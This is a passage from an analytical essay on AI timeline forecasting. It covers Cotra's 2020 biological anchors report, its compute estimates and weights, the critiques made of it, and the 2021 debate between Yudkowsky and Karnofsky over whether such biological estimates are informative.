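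An exchange with Kurzweil in about 2004 better shows how Yudkowsky's thinking had changed. Kurzweil had projected ever cheaper computing for decades after computers matched the brain. Yudkowsky asked why the curve would stay on track once AIs thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that the faster research would keep it on track. Yudkowsky considered this a "bizarre worship of graphs", because human minds produce Moore's law, and he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once other minds took over. His calculation in *Staring into the Singularity* had rested on the same idea, but he had since dropped its other assumption, that AI would arrive when computers reached the brain's speed.

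The change was also one of emphasis, since *Singularity Analysis*, another of Yudkowsky's early pages, already separated a seed AI's intelligence from its efficiency and from the power of its hardware. It noted that hardware improves only over months, at the pace of Moore's law. With these quantities separated, he could use a hardware trend to predict only the power of the hardware.

### Neural networks and the debate with Hanson

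In *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable about AI research, Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people can add numbers but don't know how they do it. Some of its experts want to build an adding machine by entering arithmetical facts by hand, while others hope to train neural networks to do arithmetic without ever understanding how the networks do it. One blames weak hardware, and uses Moore's law to predict that calculators will match the brain on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. All of them are trying to build the machine without first learning how addition works, and Yudkowsky's moral was that people who lack a basic insight have to find it.

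The parable works because addition has a short, exact method that anyone can learn. If recognizing a face or continuing a conversation has no such method, training a network on examples may be the sensible approach. Yudkowsky also objected to neural networks in *Failure by Analogy* (2008), criticizing the hope that a machine would think because it resembled the brain in a few respects. This was a fair criticism of much of the publicity for neural networks, but gave no reason to expect them to stall.

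In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on their shared blog about how suddenly AI might transform the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that a company with a set of self-improving tools might soon dominate most industries. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something of "the same order of Cool" as the invention of animal or human brains. The two disagreed about how often anything deserves to be ranked that highly.

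Hanson thought an AI's ability would come mostly from a large stock of content, which many organizations would build up and trade. He had some sympathy for Cyc, Lenat's later project, whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design that determines how a system learns. Human brains resemble those of chimpanzees, yet people learn physics and law, which evolution never equipped them to do. He therefore expected a good enough architecture to work across many fields without programmers adapting it to each one.

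### What the 2010s did to these expectations

In his 2004 slides, McCarthy said that human-level AI would not come from more of the same, whether that meant a thousandfold increase in computer speed, more facts in Cyc, or bigger neural networks. He was right about Cyc, which never became a route to general intelligence, but bigger neural networks on faster computers became the basis of the field.

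McCarthy's most specific example was Go. In 2007 he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous. He thought Go was difficult because a player must divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, though its designers hadn't programmed any such division. They trained neural networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself, and combined the networks with a search through possible moves. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go and chess from the rules alone. McCarthy had predicted that better understanding would produce chess programs that did far less computation, and AlphaZero examined only about a thousandth as many chess positions per second as the best conventional program. But it did much more calculation for each position, and its training required thousands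 of specialized chips.

Progress in language was even stronger evidence against McCarthy's view. He wrote in 2007 that programs didn't understand language well enough to learn much by reading. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) to predict the next token in huge collections of text. GPT-3 was built in broadly the same way as GPT-2 but was about a hundred times larger, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Both used the transformer, a network design from 2017, so an insight theorist can credit part of this progress to an idea. But McCarthy had a very different kind of idea in mind, a theory of common sense that programmers could write down in logic.

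In his 2004 slides, McCarthy allowed that neural networks "should work eventually" if their designers took a more general approach, and that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how. He preferred logic partly because success with it would bring that understanding. Much as he feared, deep learning has produced systems that perform well but that their makers only partly understand.

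Later AI systems partly supported Yudkowsky in his debate with Hanson, but they also surprised him. AlphaZero and GPT-3 worked across tasks with very little tinkering for each one, which supported his view of architecture, although GPT-3 also depended on an immense stock of human writing, much as Hanson might have expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that his claims about how well AI architectures would generalize and scale had been lower bounds, so the actual results could exceed them. Judging by how he felt when AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, he wrote, "I think I must've sorta forgot that myself." He conceded that he had underestimated how far such systems could go, but not that anyone could have dated AGI from the brain's computing power.

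A person can believe that AI needs new ideas without believing that its date is unpredictable, or the reverse. In 1999 Yudkowsky believed that brilliant design mattered most and still forecast AI for 2020. McCarthy argued that AI needs fundamental new ideas and that therefore nobody can predict when it will come. If larger networks can replace most of those ideas, his argument loses its main premise. Yudkowsky's later argument doesn't depend on that premise, because it assumes only that some requirement for AGI is unknown. Someone who was certain in 2012 that neural networks would keep improving with size would still have had to work out how large a network AGI needed, and neither the brain nor Moore's law gave the answer directly.

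## The 2020 biological anchors report and how it reached its date

In her report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra tried to estimate how large a network a transformative model would need, how much compute its training would take, and when somebody could afford it. She kept Moravec's comparison with the brain's speed as a first step, but spent most of her effort on the compute needed for training.

The draft is dated July 2020. Cotra's technical advisers were Christiano and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that made the report public, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked people not to circulate the main graphs, because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

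### From the brain's speed to a training run

Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. She relied on a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons) and that each carries 0.1 to 2 signals per second.

She then raised the figure tenfold, to 10^16 FLOP/s, for a model built with 2020 methods. A brief survey by Christiano had found that machines tend to use ten to a thousand times more energy than their natural counterparts, but a model wouldn't need every ability that evolution gave people. She weighed these considerations to choose the factor of ten, and put a wide range around it.

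Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. In most neural networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations per input. A model working at human speed might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, because developers have a reason to keep the number of parameters down. A model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 and slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

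Larger networks also need more training examples. Theory suggests that the number of examples should rise in proportion to the number of parameters, but experiments had found both slower and faster growth. Cotra settled on 1,700 × P^0.8 examples for a network with P parameters, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many.

The last quantity is the training horizon, H, which is how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, meaning the time in which the model gets through as much as a person does in one second. If the model performs F operations per subjective second, each example costs F × H, and the whole run costs:

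training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Cotra tried this on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed it would need a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's. The formula gives about 65 billion examples and a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had built one.

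### The training horizon

The horizon, H, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, and because training compute is proportional to H, all of that uncertainty carries over to the total compute estimate.

Each prediction by a language model trained to predict the next word can be checked immediately, so the model's horizon is very short. Cotra thought that models trained this way could do a good deal of paid work, such as routine programming or answering customers' calls. She suggested training a model to answer calls by using internet text, then transcripts of real calls, and then people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used much the same three steps to produce ChatGPT two years later.

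She doubted that such a model could transform the economy by itself, because it would have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as fast as people do, and gradient descent learns very slowly. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few years. Developers might therefore have to use gradient descent to produce a model with a better way of learning, much as evolution produced animals that learn quickly. Each round of selection for better learning took about a generation, so by analogy each training example might have to last for months or years.

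But Cotra saw several ways around this. People can reward a promising step without waiting for the final result, as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can divide a long task into short pieces of reasoning, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of only about two minutes in matches that last about twenty. It was mediocre at overall strategy but beat human players because it was so good at fast combat.

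If training needs a mixture of short and long examples, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. Cotra had no way to tell which was closer to the truth. She divided the range into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years), and based a separate biological anchor on each.

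### Six anchors and their weights

The lifetime anchor, one of the other three that use biology differently, starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this figure by about a thousand, partly because existing models needed far more examples than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language.

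For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's speed and a horizon of years but reduced the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. On this view, evolution searched through short genomes that produce large brains rather than through all possible large brains. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If the genome's length determined the cost, the video-game learner should have cost less than $3 million, but researchers' various attempts at something like it had failed.

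The evolution anchor covers the case in which developers do no better than natural selection did. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor since then resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying the three gives 10^41 FLOP. (Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* has 10^45, but 10^41 is the figure in the report.)

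| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor allows | none | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the minimum compute required is close to that anchor's estimate. Each anchor's distribution spans many orders of magnitude around its median.

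Before combining the distributions, she cut off their lower ends. AlphaStar, which she took to be the largest training run of 2019, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If so little compute were enough for transformative AI, she argued, some company would already have built it, or would at least be making a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, and treated the absence of such AI as progressively weaker evidence against larger amounts, up to 10^27. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability, which is why its median moved from 10^27 to 10^28. The argument is reasonable for amounts of compute that companies had already used on a wide variety of projects, but weaker for amounts a hundred or a thousand times larger, because companies had hardly tried them and may not have known what they would get.

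Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, because it makes no allowance for shortcuts in training. She gave an 80 per cent chance that the compute it estimated, or less, would be enough, and a 90 per cent chance for the evolution anchor. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's training run amounted to less than a second of evolution at the rate she had estimated. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred. She acknowledged that dividing the probability among the anchors depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

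### Chips, budgets and algorithms

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra forecast how much compute a dollar would buy, how much someone would spend on one training run, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the requirements.

She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, based on recent trends, and to level off after falling about a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to jump from a few million dollars in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2025, and then double every two years. Epoch AI notes that she capped this spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP, with the Manhattan Project and similar programmes as precedents. The cap is well beyond what a single company would normally risk, but she thought transformative AI would be worth more to a government than those projects were.

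Her estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six well-known image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the running time of software for a class of optimization problems had halved every 13 months on fixed hardware.

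Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers could directly measure and improve performance on image recognition, but not on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She chose halving times of between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total improvement at levels ranging from a hundredfold for the lifetime anchor to a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints, she admitted that she had hardly looked into how fast algorithms improve, and that she had given this part of her forecasting model less time than any of the other three.

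### A date from the medium-horizon anchor

The medium-horizon anchor has a typical horizon of about 32,000 seconds (just under nine hours). Under the rule for training data, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. Multiplying the number of examples by the horizon and by 10^16 FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra used distributions instead of single central values, and her median was several times lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

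For this anchor she assumed that the requirement would halve every two years until it had fallen a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, a figure she called optimistic even for a well-run project. If the largest economy starts at $21 trillion and grows 3 per cent a year, the budget and the requirement move like this:

| Year | Largest budget for one run | FLOP it buys | FLOP required |
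|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The lines cross in about 2044. Cotra's own curves cross somewhat later because progress slows gradually as it nears each limit, rather than stopping suddenly. Until about 2040, the three trends together increase effective compute roughly 2.6-fold a year. Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold may include the steeper rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025.

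In the table, the budget rises 180-fold between 2025 and 2040, the compute a dollar buys rises 64-fold, and the requirement falls by a factor of about 180. Moravec's forecast needed only the price of computing to fall, while two-thirds of the progress in the table, measured in doublings, comes from bigger budgets and better algorithms.

### The forecast and its caveats

With all the anchors combined, the model gives a 10 per cent chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if every anchor was too low, which lowers the 2100 figure. The evolution anchor also lowers it because that anchor remains mostly unaffordable. On her assumptions, the largest budget in 2100 would be about $2 trillion, which would buy some 2 × 10^35 FLOP, while the median requirement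 would still be 10^36.

She also supplied a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of several forecasts, quotes her probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 per cent on the conservative inputs, 18 per cent on her best guess and 45 per cent on the aggressive ones. A planner deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI within sixteen years would learn more from that spread than from the median.

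All these figures are for one route to transformative AI, training a single very large model with methods like those of 2020. Some other route might need less compute, such as a collection of specialized models, or one model that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Epoch AI calls the method unusually brute-force and suggests reading its date as a soft upper bound. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, later defended the report on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes.

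Besides compute, a developer needs suitable data and training environments, and has to make the AI system reliable. Regulation or a general slump in AI research could also cause delay. Cotra therefore expected her forecasting model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near future, when developers would have little time to solve such problems. She expected it to understate the chance for later decades, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled out around mid-century, and rounded her median from 2052 to 2050.

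### Objections to the model's construction

A year later Yudkowsky rejected the anchors altogether, but other critics accepted the general approach and objected to how Cotra had carried it out. David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, reviewed an early draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra treated the anchors as rival theories and averaged them, and the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Statisticians often instead treat estimates as imperfect measurements of the same number and give the more precise ones more weight. That would produce a much narrower range, but it makes sense only if the measurements roughly agree, and 10^28 and 10^41 don't.

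Alexander noted that the stranger high and low anchors roughly cancel, so using the medium-horizon anchor alone barely changes the forecast. The date stays near 2050 even without the anchor that counts nematodes. The stranger anchors mainly affect the extremes of the forecast, including the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century.

One objection to the evolution anchor was that Cotra had counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their world. A reply in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* leaves out the worms and assigns a graphics card to each of about 10 billion human-sized creatures. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per card, enough for nearly photorealistic scenery, the environment would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. By this estimate, including it would add only about half of what Cotra had allowed for the brains. The reply acknowledges that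 the cost of simulating environments may not fall as fast as the cost of training. Cotra also thought developers could easily improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations, but she left the figure alone because she might have undercounted what evolution did.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a more damaging criticism. He argued that the whole model depended on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, because with enough growth in computing power even rerunning evolution eventually becomes affordable. The model is indeed very sensitive to this assumption. If chips become only 144 times more cost-effective before progress stops, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78 per cent to 34. A further sixfold improvement raises it to 52 per cent, and another hundredfold improvement raises it only to 66.

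A factor of six matters more than a factor of a hundred partly because, with a 144-fold improvement, the largest budget in 2100 buys about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, almost exactly what the medium-horizon anchor requires by then. A little more progress takes the budget past that requirement, and this anchor has the most weight.

Alexander replied that continued progress in chips was one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. The comparison is weak, because Cotra could ignore meteors but had to choose a limit for chip progress, and a plausible lower limit would have pushed her median past the end of the century. Alexander also argued, more convincingly, that the model is still useful for turning a forecast for chips into a date for AI.

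Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that "she spent time on the wrong things", though he didn't mind her saying how little time she had spent on this forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from 2022, makes a similar point about all three trends that determine what developers can afford. Cotra had put most of her work into the hardest part, estimating how much compute a model would need with the methods of 2020. But a long forecast is also very sensitive to growth rates, and she could have checked those against far more data.

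Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single fixed rates for the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms. He thought these rates should also have been distributions and should have changed over time. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he wrote that he had collected his disagreements before working out their effect, which was to make the forecast date earlier.

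The medium-horizon example supports him, though the limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as its speed. If algorithms improve twice as fast as Cotra assumed, the requirement reaches its floor in 2030 instead of 2040, but the budget still doesn't reach it until about 2044, so the date doesn't change. If the floor is also removed, the date moves to about 2036. Cotra offered alternative inputs for people to try, but she didn't vary these rates and limits at random in the main calculation, so her probabilities don't reflect her uncertainty about them.

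Supporters saw this flexibility as the model's great strength. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared the model with those climate scientists use and argued that it assumes very little. Someone who believes data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the initial requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. This makes the model useful for finding where two forecasters disagree. It also lets people accept the whole framework and reach very different dates. At least one early user who changed the inputs got a median of about 2030.

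## The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky wanted people to stop using Cotra's calculation, whereas critics such as Roodman and Hobbhahn wanted to repair it. In his December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argues with the imaginary Moravec, then with somebody on the internet who has added up all the computation in evolution, and finally with a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. He thought each of them had noticed the previous forecaster's error and then made nearly the same one with a different biological quantity.

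Open Philanthropy's opinion mattered because of its money. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 assessment of the dispute, Alexander put its funds at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety. In 2025, Yudkowsky still believed that bad forecasts had controlled the funding, and he invited people to prove him wrong in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

Karnofsky answered the essay on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). By then, commenters had made many of the best objections. Most commenters disagreed with Yudkowsky, even though he had founded the site they were writing on.

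### Whether compute deserves most of the attention

Yudkowsky's central argument is that the date of AGI depends on three quantities (the available hardware, the state of knowledge, and the hardware that AGI requires) and that forecasters can graph only the first. He was still sure that AGI would come, because the amount of hardware it requires keeps falling and must eventually meet the amount available. In his view, Moravec had studied chips and the retina because he could measure them, rather than because they could settle the date.

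Shulman, who had links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's own institute, wrote the highest-voted comment. He agreed that a forecast should take account of compute, research effort and time. But he gave compute "pride of place" because it had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while research effort had grown by only a few. Faster computers also let researchers run more experiments, and make it worth developing algorithms that would be useless on slower machines. If hardware gets some of the credit for those algorithms, it explains even more of the progress.

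Kosoy replied that research effort is different from knowledge. A laboratory that employs ten people for twenty years accumulates twenty years of discoveries without adding staff, so a field can learn a great deal while its workforce hardly changes. He was right, and this defeats the simplest version of Shulman's argument. But Shulman also had more direct evidence, such as experiments that run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. In these experiments, hardware tended to account for more of the improvement than software did.

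Christiano described one such experiment with chess programs. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the compute the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. By that measure hardware mattered more. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because no realistic amount of compute would bring the 1995 program up to that standard.

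Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, had a theory that explains both results. He thought that every algorithm improves with compute within a certain range, beyond which extra compute achieves little. Within an old algorithm's range, switching to a new one may help only about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The new algorithm's main advantage is that it keeps improving long after the old one has stopped. Xu therefore credited most progress to compute, even though it took new ideas to make the extra compute useful.

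Kosoy pointed out that this works only if researchers always find a suitable algorithm soon after the hardware for it appears. She also doubted that a single smooth curve would relate compute to performance across very different algorithms. She noticed, too, that Xu's theory undermines Cotra's main anchors. If brain-sized networks built with 2020 methods level off before they reach human ability, no realistic amount of compute will be enough, and the methods that replace them may need quite different amounts.

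Cotra had tried to define the requirement to allow for some new ideas. In a comment, she asked readers to imagine a large team of good researchers starting a task in a particular year. They have two to five years, and they can buy unlimited compute at that year's price, even if the world doesn't have enough computers to supply it. The requirement is the amount they would buy. The definition covers anything the team could invent in those few years, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the number. Xu admitted that this was the main difficulty. He thought an estimate in 2020 FLOP could go wrong as an estimate in watts from 1950 would.

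Yudkowsky was right that a compute trend can't give a date by itself, and none of these replies shows how to work out the requirement reliably. But Cotra had tried to estimate all three quantities. To justify discarding her estimate, he needed to show that people know practically nothing about the requirement, which is a much stronger claim than saying their knowledge of it is poor.

### The brain's 20 watts

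Yudkowsky's comparison with energy is his best attempt to support that stronger claim. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know something about how the body turns food into energy and how chips use electricity. They know much less about how the brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock," and he thought that if people learned how either one uses computation, they would find it just as silly to compare the amounts.

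Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec objects that evolution had no foresight, so if it produced general intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers with the same amount shouldn't find the task so hard. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, supercomputers should already have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky listed the conditions under which he would take an anchor based on power use seriously. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, not counting wasted power. It would have to show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use, then start succeeding at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. There would also have to be no better quantity to measure. He thought computation met these conditions, and that more power would be useful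 mainly because it allowed more computation.

The evidence for the first condition was good, since larger training runs had been producing better models for years. The comparison with insects was much weaker. Cotra had judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. Alexander asked, "Impressive at what?" Neither the bee nor the program can both play StarCraft and find flowers, so their abilities are hard to compare.

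Alexander was more persuaded by Christiano's survey of natural and artificial designs, which Cotra had used to choose her tenfold allowance for the inefficiency of machines. Natural designs were usually better by a few orders of magnitude, and a forecaster can add an uncertainty of that size to a model. But the estimates spanned five orders of magnitude, and they change as technology improves. Alexander noted that solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than plants a few decades ago and may overtake them in a few more.

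Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who defended the essay, restated Yudkowsky's objection without the analogy about watts. He argued that evolution and human research search for intelligence in such different ways that the computation used by one is a poor guide to how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that even when two processes are very different, one can be a reasonable guide to the most computation the other will need. He thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

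The amount of computation evolution used clearly affects what a forecaster who knows little else should expect. Suppose the forecaster knows only that AGI needs more than the 10^23 FLOP of AlphaStar's training run and no more than the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor. If the probability is spread evenly over those 18 orders of magnitude, half of it lies below 10^32 FLOP. The largest training runs would reach that level around 2042 at Cotra's growth rate for effective compute, about 2.6-fold a year. If evolution had used 10^61 FLOP instead, the same calculation would give about 2066. Neither date deserves much trust, because the even spread reflects little more than ignorance.

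The watts argument therefore refutes the claim that AGI will need about as much computation as the brain, but it doesn't make biology irrelevant. It also counts against one of Yudkowsky's own arguments, that the brain's wasteful use of energy is evidence that a mind could run on less computation. When a commenter defended the brain's energy efficiency, another objected that the dispute was about how efficiently the brain uses computation. That objection is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's half-million-fold figure for wasted energy.

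### Whether better knowledge makes the date too late

Besides finding Cotra's date unreliable, Yudkowsky thought it was too late, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". A person in 2006 might have estimated that AGI would take 10^43 FLOP because repeating evolution was the only method they could describe. Yudkowsky thought at the time that this figure was ridiculously high. He hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would replace evolutionary search, but he expected people to find something more efficient than a method whose main attraction was that it required no understanding. By 2020, forecasters could describe a method that needed less compute, and he expected people to find an even more efficient one before 2050. Many researchers have strong reasons to look for such a method, and they would have thirty years to find it.

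Cotra had already assumed in her forecast that better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that developers would do something else instead of carrying out a more efficient version of her enormous training run. He thought her assumption failed when tested against the histories of GPT-2 and AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky also offered a compromise to people who insisted on biological estimates. They could imagine a scale with the compute needed to evolve brains at the top and the compute needed to run one brain at the bottom. Someone with an unlimited computer in 1960 might have had to repeat evolution, while someone who knows about gradient descent can start about ten orders of magnitude lower. Future discoveries should lower the requirement further. He called this "nothing but a clever argument", meant to help people make the same mistakes with slightly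 better results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI and used Cotra's framework, replied that it already worked this way. Its lifetime and evolution anchors mark the two ends of a scale, and a user can choose any distribution in between. Kokotajlo ignored Cotra's six anchors and entered his own. Still, the scale helps show how far apart she and Yudkowsky were. Her medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is about ten orders of magnitude above the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while a person grows up. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the requirement by at most three orders of magnitude.

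The Open Philanthropy character asks why Yudkowsky's reasoning wouldn't have led him to tell Moravec in 1988 that AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky admits the objection has some force, since as a teenager he had hoped to beat the hardware forecasts and build AI by 2005. Alexander thought it a strong objection, because earlier forecasters had erred by expecting AI too soon and Yudkowsky was now predicting that forecasters would err by expecting it too late.

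Yudkowsky has a partial defence. Moravec estimated the compute needed to run one brain, with no allowance for training, so his estimate was already near the bottom of the scale. Better knowledge could lower it much less than it could lower an estimate like Cotra's. But this defence depends on knowing how much training AI needs, and Yudkowsky himself said that Moravec could not have known this in 1988.

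### Can a useless estimate be predictably late?

Near the end of the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character notices that Yudkowsky has made two conflicting claims. If a very large network trained with 2020 methods would reach human ability with roughly the estimated amount of compute, then AGI is probably possible by Cotra's date. New ideas may bring it sooner, so her date is likely to be late, but it is still informative. If such a network might not work with any amount of compute, her date may be badly wrong in either direction.

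New knowledge reduces the compute needed for AGI. That makes AGI come earlier than Cotra predicted only if the true requirement with 2020 methods was near or below her estimate, or if the requirement falls enough faster than she assumed to make up the difference. Yudkowsky had given a reason to think the true requirement with 2020 methods was far above her estimate. He suspected that a GPT-style network would stop improving well before it reached human level, even at the size Cotra had calculated for a brain-sized model. If so, new ideas would have to make up that difference before they could bring AGI earlier than she predicted.

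Yudkowsky, who wrote the character's lines himself, answers that there is "some justice to that". He then separates his claim that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive from his view, based on his own understanding of AI, that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late.

The revised position is consistent, because someone with better information can know that an estimate is too late without learning anything from it. But Yudkowsky didn't show what his own view was based on, and Alexander wondered whether he was supposed to revise his beliefs towards a black box with "EARLY" written on it. Yudkowsky refused to name a median year, partly because he feared that any number he wrote down would be worse than his intuition, though he admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

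The concession therefore weakens Yudkowsky's case considerably. Readers who don't share his intuitions about AI have no strong reason to think Cotra's date is too late, unless they believe that something like the 2020 method would work. Readers who do believe that can use the date much as Karnofsky recommended.

### Karnofsky's soft upper bound

Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky spent most of the essay attacking an assumption Cotra hadn't made, that developers would use the compute-intensive method she had analyzed. He thought a method that needed less compute would bring the date forward without making her calculation useless. He suspected that the person on the internet in Yudkowsky's essay had also meant the 10^43 figure as an upper bound.

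Karnofsky had given this reading on Cold Takes before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. He thought it almost certain that nobody would build transformative AI by such blind trial and error. He expected limited systems to become profitable and attract money and data. Broader systems would then develop from them until some combination could automate much of scientific research. But by 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers would be "swimming in compute", and they would have had forty years to solve their other problems.

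| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

A date by which something has only an even chance of happening is a weak upper bound. Karnofsky explained that he would normally give a 60 to 65 per cent chance to something he'd be mildly surprised not to see, but that he had lowered this estimate because people who predict something so extraordinary bear a burden of proof. He used the report mainly to reject extreme opinions, such as that the chance by 2060 was less than 25 per cent. Yudkowsky also had some basis for thinking that Cotra was trying to find the most likely date, since she had used hers as a central estimate.

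The argument then depends on whether something like the 2020 method would work. Yudkowsky called this assumption "not only tentative but probably false". Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but he considered the assumption "tentative and probably true" if the method could include a few changes, far more compute and decades of further work. He complained that Yudkowsky had spent little of his long essay on this point. The complaint is reasonable, because if Karnofsky was right about the method, most of Yudkowsky's other arguments only support an earlier date.

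Karnofsky also doubted that a new method would dominate AI by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and neural networks had attracted researchers on and off throughout the field's history. Methods had perhaps changed more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because the earlier methods weren't making much progress.

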